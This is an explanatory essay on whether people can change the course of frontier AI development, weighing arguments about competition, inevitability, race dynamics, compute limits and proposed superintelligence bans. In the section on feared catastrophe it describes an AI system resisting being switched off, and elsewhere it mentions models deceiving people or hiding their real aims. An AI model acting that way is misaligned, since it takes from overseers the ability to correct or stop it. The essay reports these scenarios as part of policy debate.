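# Can Humanity Change the Course of Advanced AI Development, and Does Public Understanding of the Danger Help?

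## What it would mean to change the course of AI development

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems learn from very large amounts of text and other data, and can then write, program, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. A handful of companies build them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, along with several developers in China. Some of these companies aim to build superintelligence, which is AI that surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual work.

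In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that his rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call. But President Donald Trump has stressed that America must win the AI race against China, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Whether anyone can change the technology's course while companies and states compete to build it is a separate question from whether they should. People who agree about the danger often disagree about whether such a change is possible.

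### Four things that could change

The pace of development is how fast the most capable systems improve. A slowdown lowers it, a pause stops work for a time, and a ban is meant to last. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks for a slowdown. He writes that pacing means companies take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirm it. Pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress," he adds.

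Companies and governments could also change what kinds of AI systems get built. They could put more effort into single-purpose tools, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, and less into systems that act on their own for days. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a general strategy of this sort, differential technological development, in which societies delay harmful technologies and speed up those that protect against them. Amodei thinks companies should pursue recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, "very carefully, if at all".

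An upper limit is a level of capability that nobody may exceed. A ban on superintelligence would set one, but companies could still race up to it. Safeguards are conditions on development, such as tests before release, protection against theft, and access for inspectors. TVW reports that the Trump administration has chosen a voluntary safeguard, in which developers let US intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release.

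A government can tighten safeguards without changing the pace of development, or cap capability without controlling the pace below the cap. In practice the four overlap, since a compulsory test that takes six months also slows development. The distinction is still useful, because someone who says that nobody can stop AI may be right about a cap but wrong about safeguards.

### Changed compared with what

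A law or campaign changes the course of AI development if AI develops differently than it would have without it, so comparing development before and after isn't enough. Suppose a company postpones a new model by two months after a public outcry. If its engineers needed those two months anyway to fix faults, the outcry made no difference. If a rival released an equivalent model in the meantime, the delay affected the company but had little effect on AI development overall. If the company then works faster and returns to its old schedule within a year, the outcry slowed it only temporarily.

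A policy that works can also look like a failure, because AI may keep advancing quickly even if it would have advanced faster without the policy. Amodei writes of his own plan, "Progress will still seem fast". Pollution control has the same problem. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on how societies manage dangerous innovations, describes polluting activity growing at roughly the same rate as advances reduce the pollution per unit of activity. Someone who looked only at total pollution might conclude that decades of regulation had achieved nothing.

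Nobody can observe what would have happened without a measure, so evidence of its effect has to come from comparisons with a company's earlier announcements, the previous trend, or the record of a country or company that the measure did not affect. None of these comparisons works very well for AI. The leading companies watch one another closely, so a pause at one may change plans at the others, leaving no unaffected case for comparison.

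### Who decides

The companies make the immediate decisions about what to train and when to release it. Universities once did much of the basic research, but by 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked (Chesterman 2025, *Silicon Sovereigns*). Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, writes in *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times) that nine of the twelve leading companies have set thresholds for when a model is powerful enough to need extra caution. Each company sets its own threshold, and there is no common benchmark.

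The companies depend on investors, who supply money and expect a return, and on the makers of advanced chips. Very few firms help produce the chips that frontier AI needs. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI research and one of the best-known scientists to warn about it, sees this as a possible way for governments to influence AI development.

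The American and Chinese governments matter most. According to Miailhe, the United States has roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union about 5 percent, but he gives no source, so these figures are best read as rough proportions. Trump has also signed executive orders to limit AI regulation by individual American states. Chesterman finds that governments outside the European Union have been wary of new AI laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. Most countries have had even less of a say. A United Nations advisory body found that more than a hundred states had no part in any of the prominent international AI governance efforts it examined, while the G7 countries belonged to all of them.

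Voters come last in this chain and act mainly through the others, by electing governments or making some policies damaging for them. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that the people who carry most of the risk do not make the decisions.

### Competitive pressure

Competitive pressure is what an actor expects to lose by holding back while its rivals do not. Two bakeries on the same street might both prefer to close on Sundays, but whichever closes alone loses its Sunday customers, and perhaps some of its weekday ones, so both stay open. States can face the same pressure. Two countries that fish the same sea can both see the stock shrinking, but a government that cuts its own fleet's catch may only leave more fish for its neighbour's fleet.

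An AI company's users, staff and investors could all move to a quicker rival. Miailhe says that companies shift their own caution thresholds as the race intensifies, for fear of losing their edge, and Amodei writes that a commercially driven "race to the bottom" can make the dangers of AI more acute. Bengio says that many in the West reject a slowdown because China might leap ahead, while the Chinese government speeds up partly because it fears what the United States might do with AI. More recently, he described the contests between the two countries and between companies as a struggle for dominance, in remarks to WIRED that appear in Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*.

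The two pressures also reinforce each other. Amodei wants the industry to slow down, but he builds frontier AI partly because abstaining might leave it to authoritarian powers.

Each side acts on what it *expects* to lose by holding back. A baker who wrongly believes that the shop opposite will open on Sunday opens too, and in theoretical models of racing, the outcome depends largely on what each side believes about the other.

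### The feared catastrophe, and the dispute over its likelihood

The catastrophe at issue is AI causing mass death, a permanent loss of human control or human extinction. It could result from misuse, such as a group using AI to design a pathogen, or from the system itself. Engineers design how a modern AI learns rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and Bengio points out that the result is so complex and opaque that unwanted goals are hard to detect. A system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not achieve the goal once it was off. If it were much more capable than people, it might succeed in stopping them from switching it off.

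Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligence, told TVW that building superintelligence with current methods and understanding "would go catastrophically wrong". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks such fears are overblown. He considers centralised control of AI the bigger danger, because people will get most of their information through AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that no validated model or method supports such probability estimates,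 and that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a better justification than a guess.

These estimates vary partly because there are no past cases to count. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, cites a project in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 at under 5 percent. He also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who finds 10 percent "not unreasonable" and adds that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". How much people should be ready to give up to change the course of AI depends on who is right, but whether they can change it does not.

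### Hearing of a danger, understanding it and acting on it

Public concern about AI can mean awareness, understanding or salience. People are aware of a danger if they have heard of it, and they understand it if they know how it could arise. It is salient to them if they rank it high enough to act or vote on. For example, a family living beside a river may be aware that it floods, and even understand that the water would come up through the drains, but still spend its savings on a new kitchen. If the flood risk were salient, the family would buy a flood barrier instead.

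Any of these can occur without much of the others. A frightening headline may make AI risk salient for a week to someone who could not explain how a computer program would kill anyone. That person may then support a measure that does nothing to reduce the danger. LeCun has debated the subject with Bengio many times and knows the argument well, but he rejects it. So explaining the danger to people will not necessarily make them want restraint.

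Bengio worries most about the step to salience. He writes that many people, including decision-makers, now know that AI might be catastrophic, but he doubts that they imagine it vividly or would take unconventional measures to prevent it. Attention is also limited, and Harford complains that talk of AI doom distracts people from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Polls on whether people have heard of the danger, or worry about it once an interviewer brings it up, are therefore weak evidence of how they will vote.

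### Too early or too late

Anyone who wants to steer a technology also has to choose when to do it. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty, now called Collingridge's dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. For example, scientists worked out how exhaust fumes produce Los Angeles smog only in the 1950s, when millions of people already depended on driving and a large industry had an interest in selling them cars.

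Amodei's view of the 2023 proposal to pause AI fits the early half of the dilemma. He thinks a pause made little sense then because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He considers today's models a rich source of evidence. But dependence on AI has grown too. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Bengio notes that laws and treaties can take years or decades, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that the opportunity to set up effective rules may not last indefinitely. If all this is right, the period between too early and too late to change AI's course could be short.

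The dilemma does not prove that control is impossible, an extreme reading that *Social Control of Technological Risks* calls clearly refuted by experience. Regulators have often known enough to act in time because a new machine gave off familiar pollutants. They knew less about how a disaster might unfold in nuclear power or civil aviation, but control was still feasible because technically competent organisations ran a limited number of facilities or highly standardised equipment, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle. The article, which predates ChatGPT, lists artificial intelligence among the hard cases because it is a loose collection of methods whose risks depend heavily on use. That seems fair for AI as a whole. Frontier AI looks less diffuse, since few companies can build it and they all need scarce chips, but it lacks the political agreement that nuclear safety had.

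Collingridge's remedies included keeping several technical options open and preferring technologies that make mistakes easy to correct. These remedies work as long as society survives the mistake, and people who fear extinction from AI doubt that it would.

### Three positions

The dispute over whether people can change the course of AI has three main positions:

- Competition fixes the course, because any company or state that holds back only hands the lead to another.
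- Governments can stop the most dangerous development, superintelligence above all, if the main powers agree on a limit and can enforce it.
- Governments and companies can manage the pace and strengthen safeguards, but they cannot halt the advance.

Surveys do not always separate support for slowing AI development from support for stopping it. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. That figure combines people who want a ban with people who want an extra year.

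The positions differ largely on matters of fact. They disagree about whether a rival would hold back if it were confident that others would too, and whether AI companies or states have ever held back when doing so seriously hurt their own interests. They also disagree about whether inspectors could detect a forbidden project before it was finished. Earlier generations restrained some dangerous technologies, but possibly under conditions that don't hold for AI. It is also uncertain whether people who come to understand the danger will care enough to base their votes on it, and whether legislators would respond if they did.

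## The case that competition fixes the course

In October 2025 the three founders of Mechanize, an American start-up, argued in *The future of AI is already written* that nobody can steer AI (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compared humanity to a stream running down into a valley, rather than a ship's captain who can choose a destination. In their comparison, people can put barriers in the stream's way by banning some technologies and promoting others, but the water still reaches the valley floor. "To a first approximation, the future course of civilization has already been fixed," they wrote, and they attributed this to physical constraints and economic incentives.

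Mechanize has a commercial interest in this view. The company wants to automate all work, as Dyos reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (2025), and the essay ends with an invitation for software engineers to apply for jobs. But people with no such interest make similar arguments, and some of those arguments are good.

The essay mixes a strong claim with a weaker one. The strong claim is that people can't alter the outcome, because humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in the same order whatever it chooses. The weaker claim is that societies can delay technologies and shape their details, but can't change which ones they eventually develop. Barnett and his co-founders start with the strong claim, then grant that barriers can delay a technology and that governments may be able to regulate its use. A treaty that postponed superintelligence by thirty years would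 refute the strong claim but not the weaker one.

### How competition narrows the choice

The stream metaphor doesn't explain why all societies would develop in the same direction. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has an explanation. He wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a path that human choices can barely alter. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he recalled that scholars in his field used the term mainly to dismiss people. They studied inventions close up, where they saw engineers and officials arguing over designs and no impersonal force at work. Dafoe wanted to explain patterns that show up only from further away, such as the return of Germany and Japan to their pre-war path of economic growth within a decade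 of being devastated in the Second World War.

Dafoe argues that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through" the door that technology opens. He is replying to critics of determinism, who liked to say that technology merely opens the door and forces nobody through it.

When a new technology appears, each group can adopt it, ignore it or ban it. If one group becomes richer or better armed by using it, its neighbours have to compete with a stronger rival for land, trade and capital. Some of them copy the technology, and those that refuse gradually lose resources to those that adopted it. Eventually, the ways of living that survive are the ones that help groups compete, even if hardly anyone wanted them at the start. Farming may be an example. Dafoe notes that the health and welfare of the typical person probably fell for a long time after the agricultural revolution, yet farming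 spread.

Military competition can shape governments even when wars are rare, because governments imagine losing to a rival and reform before it happens. Aircraft designers similarly test a wing in a wind tunnel rather than build planes to see which ones crash.

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. By his account, they gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and the policy held for about two centuries. Then American steamships arrived in 1853, and Japan had to modernise quickly. Dafoe says that the Japanese did make a choice, but that it could last only as long as stronger powers left them alone.

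The pressure is weaker in some conditions. Japan had more time because it was an island, and Dafoe thinks that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. Competition also rewards a technology only if it benefits its users, and people who fear superintelligence expect it to destroy whoever builds it. Dafoe's thesis allows for this, because he placed the natural environment above military and economic competition, as a test that a civilisation can fail even after beating all its rivals. The pressure to race remains, though, because a company that expects no disaster will race anyway.

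The mechanism also depends on somebody staying outside any agreement to hold back. Japan's rulers could restrict guns at home but had no control over the American navy's. If every group capable of building a technology held back, no adopter would be left to outcompete the others. So Dafoe's mechanism is good evidence that one country cannot refuse a powerful technology forever, but much weaker evidence that all countries together cannot.

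### Simultaneous invention

Different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Barnett and colleagues give the example of Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, who independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed for a patent on the telephone on the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for a nearly identical design. The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought that such multiple discoveries were the norm in science, and that discoveries made only once needed explaining. Isolated societies have also developed similar technologies and institutions. The Aztecs and the Spanish had no contact for over ten thousand years, yet both had irrigation, currency and professional armies when they met.

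The atomic bomb fits the pattern. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) describes teams in many countries that knew in advance how important the technology might be and tried to build it. Language models may fit too. Barnett and his co-founders estimate that the computing power needed to train a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

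If Hall had never taken up chemistry, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. Similarly, an AI engineer who resigns on principle, or even a company that closes, may change little except who builds advanced AI first. But nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult, so simultaneous invention shows that many people can build a technology, not whether governments could stop all of them. The record is also biased, because historians can count the inventions that two people made at once but not the ones that nobody pursued.

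Societies also don't always converge. Luke Drago, the co-founder of another AI start-up, points out in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. These cases count against the strong claim that every society develops the same things in the same order. They count less against the weaker claim, since Mexico eventually got carts from its conquerors, much as Dafoe would predict.

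### The falling cost of a given capability

The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks that the cost of a technical advance falls exponentially over time, so that the advance goes from impossible to inevitable. His example, in *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (Windows on Theory, 2023), is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. It cost about $2 billion, almost 1 percent of the country's GDP at the time, and employed more than 100,000 people. Much of the money was spent to save time. When the project's leaders had several possible methods, they pursued all of them at once in case some failed. After the war, many countries built bombs, or came close, for far less money.

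As chips improve and researchers find more efficient ways to train models, Barak expects the cost of AI to follow the same curve. Dafoe describes a similar pattern in the history of neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI. The main ideas came long before computing was cheap enough for them to matter, and once it was, any doctoral student could try them. As the cost drops, more companies and countries can build a given system, and a ban has to stop all of them.

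Barak therefore doubts that a pause would make much long-term difference. He writes that it might create an "overhang", in which several companies or countries reach similar capabilities at about the same time. He finds it hard to predict whether that would be good or bad.

Falling cost is probably the best argument for the weaker claim, because it explains why a fixed limit on capability would get harder to enforce each year. But it undermines the strong claim, because if cost falls over time, the date of an invention depends on how much someone is willing to spend to have it early. Barak himself thinks the bomb would have arrived several years later without the Manhattan Project.

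The falling cost of matching existing AI capabilities is also weak evidence about who can build more advanced systems. borretti.me's *On Inevitability* (2026), a blog essay arguing that people can prevent superintelligence, puts the cost of advancing the frontier slightly at hundreds of billions of dollars. The essay counts only two companies at the frontier, fewer than most observers would, and argues that something so centralised is hard to call inevitable. This concentration may not last, but it makes prevention easier while it does. Nuclear weapons also became cheaper, yet as Barak notes, only nine countries had them 75 years after Hiroshima.

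### The economic value at stake

The Mechanize essay argues that companies will build AI that replaces workers because it will be worth far more than AI that assists them. A vacuum cleaner still needs someone in the room to use it, but a factory can make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. The essay applies the same logic to nearly every job and concludes that any country that refuses advanced AI will quickly fall behind.

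They know that societies have restrained some technologies and try to explain why. Governments could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas do much the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them. They concede that human cloning looks like a real exception, but argue that a country that cloned people would wait decades for any competitive advantage. They conclude that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military gains.

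Drago objects that this claim is much narrower than the original one, and that nobody could disprove it. If a society gives up a technology, a determinist can always say that its advantages must not have been decisive. This is a fair objection to the essay as written, but a determinist could answer it by listing in advance the technologies that offer a decisive advantage, and then seeing whether societies ever give one up. AI would be near the top of most such lists.

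*On Inevitability* also replies that rich countries already forgo a good deal of economic value for safety, as with nuclear power, and that humans would not be around to enjoy the wealth that superintelligence created. The second reply would persuade only people who already expect a catastrophe, because an investor who thinks the danger is small still sees an enormous potential profit.

Companies also want a different product from the one people fear. A business that wants robots to clean its offices has no use for robots it can't control. Dafoe says that AI assistants have to be reasonably safe to be good products, and that the market already gives developers a strong motive to make them so. He is less confident that the market will deal in time with problems that appear only in more advanced systems, such as a model that hides its real aims. Economic value makes widespread automation likely,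 but it doesn't determine how carefully developers build the systems, or whether anyone needs to build superintelligence to get most of the benefit.

### The rivalry with China

The American government's version of the argument focuses on China. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report from September 2026, reports that the White House favours light regulation so that American AI will surpass China's, and does not want to lose its lead. On this reasoning, if the United States slows down and China does not, the same systems will still be built, the Chinese government will have them first, and American restraint will have made no one safer.

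Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, is sceptical of most talk of inevitability, but in *Is AI dominance inevitable?* he finds the national-security case compelling, at least for weapons. A country whose adversaries are building autonomous weapons has good reason not to fall behind. He objects that people who fully accept this reasoning stop looking for ways to limit such weapons jointly.

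The main weakness of the argument from China is that it assumes China will not slow down, so it counts only against slowing down alone. Whether both countries could slow down together is a separate question, and many people doubt it. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press that a slowdown is possible in theory but "highly unrealistic" given the current state of the world. *On Inevitability* is more hopeful, arguing that Chinese leaders can understand a shared danger as well as Western ones can. Neither view follows from rivalry alone, and the behaviour of the two governments is better evidence.

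The argument also depends on how much a lead is worth. Amodei argues that countries would give up relatively little strategic advantage if they agreed to slow AI's self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first decides much. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, explains his view that the balance of power between the two countries will depend mostly on how well each spreads AI through its economy over many decades. If he is right, a delay of several months at the frontier would do the United States little harm. But Ding's account fits a technology that takes decades to spread. If AI began to improve itself rapidly, a short lead could grow into a large one, and the government's worry would be much better founded.

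### Inevitable by when?

"Inevitable" has no clear meaning without a time span, because almost anything will happen over a long enough period. *On Inevitability* observes that thermodynamics makes even human extinction inevitable in the end, but that doesn't mean anyone should hasten it. The essay suggests attaching a number of years, so that calling superintelligence "10-inevitable" means nobody can prevent it from arriving within ten years. People can argue about that claim and later find out whether it was true.

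The weaker claim is compatible with a long delay. Barnett and colleagues set aside human cloning because only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. By that standard, they could still call superintelligence inevitable if the world went without it for a generation. For most other purposes, a twenty-five-year delay would be a huge change in the course of AI. Researchers could use the time to learn how to control such systems, and many people alive today would live out their lives before the systems arrived. Japan's policy of going without guns failed in the long run, but it lasted two centuries, or about eight generations.

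Barak believes that what can be built will be built, and he expects regulation to have minimal effect on AI's capabilities in the long run. But he also thinks that decisions made now by the first developers and by governments can profoundly affect what follows. In his view, it was not inevitable that the world would keep more than 3,000 thermonuclear missiles ready to launch, or that no country would use a nuclear weapon in war after 1945.

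### Acting on the belief

Dafoe's mechanism works partly through what people expect, so believing that an outcome is inevitable can help bring it about. *On Inevitability* describes how an AI executive might reason that superintelligence is coming soon whatever they do, so their company had better build it first and build it well. If the heads of several companies think this way, each sees the others racing and takes that as proof that superintelligence is inevitable.

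The belief that one is in a race has sped up dangerous projects before. *Are you really in a race?* describes how the physicist Leo Szilárd, who helped start the American atomic bomb project, and Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation during the Cold War, both thought their country was in a race that it might lose. The essay argues that the main effect in both cases was that one side accelerated on its own. Albert Einstein, who signed Szilárd's letter to President Roosevelt, later called his part the greatest mistake of his life, and Ellsberg said much the same of his. The essay advises finding out whether a race exists before joining it. Barak adds that after the war, advocates of the hydrogen bomb used inflated estimates of Soviet capabilities to win support for an all-out programme.

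Drago accuses Mechanize of inconsistency, arguing that if full automation were inevitable, the company would not need to recruit anyone. This doesn't seem to follow, because a person can believe that something is bound to happen and still want it sooner, or want to profit from it. The job advertisement does suggest that the founders think the date is not yet fixed. Eisikovits makes the simpler point that companies selling AI have an obvious interest in customers thinking they cannot do without it.

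None of this makes the belief false. If every other company is going to race, a company that stops will be left behind, however the race began. To escape the race, the rivals would have to change what they expect of one another at roughly the same time.

### What would be left for the public to do

If nothing can alter the outcome, understanding the danger can at most give people time to adapt. They can learn new skills, press for a share of the wealth AI creates, or prepare defences against its misuse. If they try to obstruct AI instead, they harm themselves and gain nothing. Barnett and colleagues think the harm would be great, since full automation could bring medical cures that dramatically extend the lives of billions of people alive today. They conclude that people should welcome automation and speed it up.

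Determinism alone doesn't support that conclusion. *Water Above the Ocean*, another reply to Mechanize, is by a self-described technological determinist who is worried for that very reason. Governments that no longer depended on their citizens' work would have less reason to look after them, and citizens would have to rely on their rulers' kindness. Someone who accepts this has a great deal to prepare for, even with no hope of stopping the technology.

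Scholars have long complained that determinism is bad for democracy. Dotson (2015), who studies the politics of technology, treats determinism's antidemocratic slant as well established and asks how people come to believe that certain technologies are unavoidable. One version of the complaint is that talk of AI's inevitable arrival deprives citizens of the chance to imagine it differently. Dafoe answers that giving people a naive idea of what they can change doesn't help them. He would rather they put their effort where it will have a lasting effect than where competition will cancel it out.

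Dafoe's view leaves people more to do than the stream metaphor suggests. He thinks individuals can matter a great deal at pivotal moments, which is partly why he went to work at DeepMind. He also thinks global coordination would almost be enough by itself for AI to go well, because a coordinated world could limit its use of the technology to what was safe. On his account, competition pushes countries to pursue AI when each decides alone, so a campaign for an agreement among the main rivals could achieve much more than a campaign for one country to renounce AI, which would probably achieve little.

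## The case that the most dangerous development can be stopped

Dafoe's mechanism favors a technology only if it benefits whoever adopts it. People who want to stop superintelligence start from this condition, then try to work out how to restrain developers who don't expect a disaster.

### Grace's case for trying

Katja Grace runs AI Impacts, a research group that studies where AI is heading. Three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, she complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who feared extinction from AI had barely considered slowing it down. By her account, her colleagues had spent about 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but dismissed a slowdown as too ambitious because it would require coordinating many people.

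She had collected their reasons over months of conversation. They said a slowdown would mostly hold back the United States and the most careful companies, so reckless developers would build advanced AI first. Nobody could coordinate the whole world, or convince even AI professors of the danger. Regulators didn't understand the technology and would write the wrong rules. Campaigning for delay would also betray friends inside the AI companies, whose goodwill mattered for safety, and it might gain the world only a couple of years.

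Grace thinks a delay of a couple of years would be worthwhile. Each year gives some of the world's eight billion people more time to work on the problem, and politics can shift. She recalls how fast people changed their minds about the coronavirus in February 2020. To the objection that slowing AI would betray machine-learning researchers, she points out that the median researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent, so many of them share the worry. In any case, she writes, researchers have no moral right to endanger the world.

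She argues that even ignorant regulators could slow AI development, because obstruction takes little skill. It takes much less knowledge to mess up a car than to make it run well, and badly designed rules slow industries down all the time. This argument works for a general slowdown but less well for a ban on one kind of system, because a clumsy rule could hold up hospital software and miss the dangerous project.

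Grace thinks people should picture coordination as part of ordinary life rather than as a world government. Almost nobody eats sand, even without a treaty, because people know it would do them no good. Many people find Victorian clothes handsome, but hardly anyone wears them in the street because it would look odd. She also notes that countries with quite different cultures have largely avoided valuable technologies such as human cloning without any explicit agreement.

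She tentatively favours trying to slow AI but says she is undecided about any particular measure. Her main complaint is that people had rejected the whole idea without thinking about it.

### When a race is worth running

The objection about losing an arms race gets the most careful treatment. Grace compares three small games, each with two players who own ten units of wealth and can either build a powerful AI or pass. Building costs one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other owns. In what she calls the suicide race, any building at all destroys everything. In the third game there is a 50 percent chance that building destroys everything, and if it doesn't, the rules of the arms race apply. One player's expected payoffs look like this:

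| Game | Neither builds | Only you build | Only your rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| 50 percent chance of destruction | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

In the arms race, you do better by building, whether or not your rival builds. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since both players end up at −1 when they could have had 0. In the suicide race, you do better by passing, whether or not your rival builds, so an actor who is sure the technology would kill it has no selfish reason to race, even if its rival is racing. The third game is an assurance game, in which the best move is to copy the other player.

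In her figures, the type of game also depends on *p*, the probability that building destroys everything. Building alone pays 9 − 20*p*, which is above zero only if *p* is below 45 percent. If your rival is building, joining in pays −1 − 10*p*, which is better than the −10 you get by not building as long as *p* is below 90 percent. So the players face a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is below 45 percent, an assurance game from 45 to 90 percent, and a suicide race above 90 percent.

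Grace stresses that she made the numbers up, and one of them matters a lot. In her games extinction costs a player ten units, the same as defeat by a rival. Suppose a player considers extinction ten times worse than defeat. The lower threshold then falls from 45 percent to about 8, while the upper one stays at 90. Someone who accepts Hinton's "not unreasonable" figure of 10 percent would prefer that nobody built, and would hold back if confident that the rival would too. But the same person would still race against a rival who was already racing. Only near-certainty of death makes it selfishly rational to stop alone. (The games do treat two projects as no more dangerous than one. If a second project adds to the danger, the case for stopping alone gets stronger.)

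Grace's friends responded to the suicide race by telling her that as long as there is some small hope of surviving, it matters enormously whose values shape the future, so it is still worth trying to win. To check this, she built a more detailed model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and one side's safety work partly helps the other. In one example, AI whose goals are not the ones its developers intended has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the rival spends nothing on safety, and the rival is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. The best strategy in the model is still to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, even though these conditions seem to favour racing. Half of the safety work carries over to the rival, who then wins with a much safer system. With other plausible settings, the model favours speed. Grace concludes only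 that the case for racing is far from obvious.

### From shared caution to a fixed limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted in 2022 that caution among the leading companies would achieve much. In passages that Grace quotes, he wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He expected five more actors to be able to build a fatal system within two years of the first, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. He thought restraint by the strongest actors would only delay catastrophe unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

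The comparison with eating sand has a serious problem, because people who eat sand harm only themselves, while a single company that disbelieves the warnings could kill everyone else. Later proposals therefore rely less on shared caution and more on a limit that binds everyone, whether or not they believe the warnings.

In *Close the Gates* (2024), Anthony Aguirre proposed limits that inspectors could express as numbers. Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wants an indefinite hard limit on the total computation used to train a single neural network, a second limit on how fast a trained network may run, and probably others.

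He argues that AI systems could match and then exceed human experts within a few years. Such systems could improve themselves, which he thinks would lead almost inevitably to powerful intelligences that nobody controls. Even before that, they would disrupt society faster than it could adapt. AI that stays near the 2024 level, which he calls "inside the Gates", could deliver nearly all the benefits people want, with risks that good governance could probably handle. If some benefits turn out to need superhuman systems, humanity can decide to build those systems later, carefully and together.

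Aguirre chose computation because it has tracked ability fairly well. Training GPT-4 took about 10^25 operations, and the largest training runs had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years. More computation reliably improves a model's score on the measure it is trained on, and its broader abilities tend to improve too, though less predictably. The limit on speed addresses a separate danger, which is that a system no smarter than a person could still get far ahead by thinking much faster. He estimates that 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second are enough to process text as fast as people do.

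As Aguirre's own discussion shows, a fixed limit on computation becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because better algorithms get more ability from the same computation. He also wrote that the systems of 2024 could not outperform top experts in their own fields. Limiting AI to that level now would require companies to withdraw products that people use every day.

By 2025 Yudkowsky was campaigning for the worldwide halt he had earlier thought out of reach. That year he and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They believe nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend, so it makes no difference whether the builder is careful or reckless, American or Chinese. In Grace's terms, they think the world is in a suicide race and most of the players haven't noticed. Their institute then published a draft international agreement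 under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and restrict research that makes AI more capable.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute sought broad support for a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports. The signatories included Hinton, an Apple co-founder, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. People who agree on little else could sign partly because the statement was short. It set a condition for lifting the ban but left open how to define superintelligence and who would stop a company that built it.

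### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had to settle those questions when they turned the position into a bill in September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, but it is the most detailed attempt so far to write the position into American law.

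Sanders's proposed ban would make it illegal to build or deploy superintelligence, according to Alina Maria Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. A system would qualify if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

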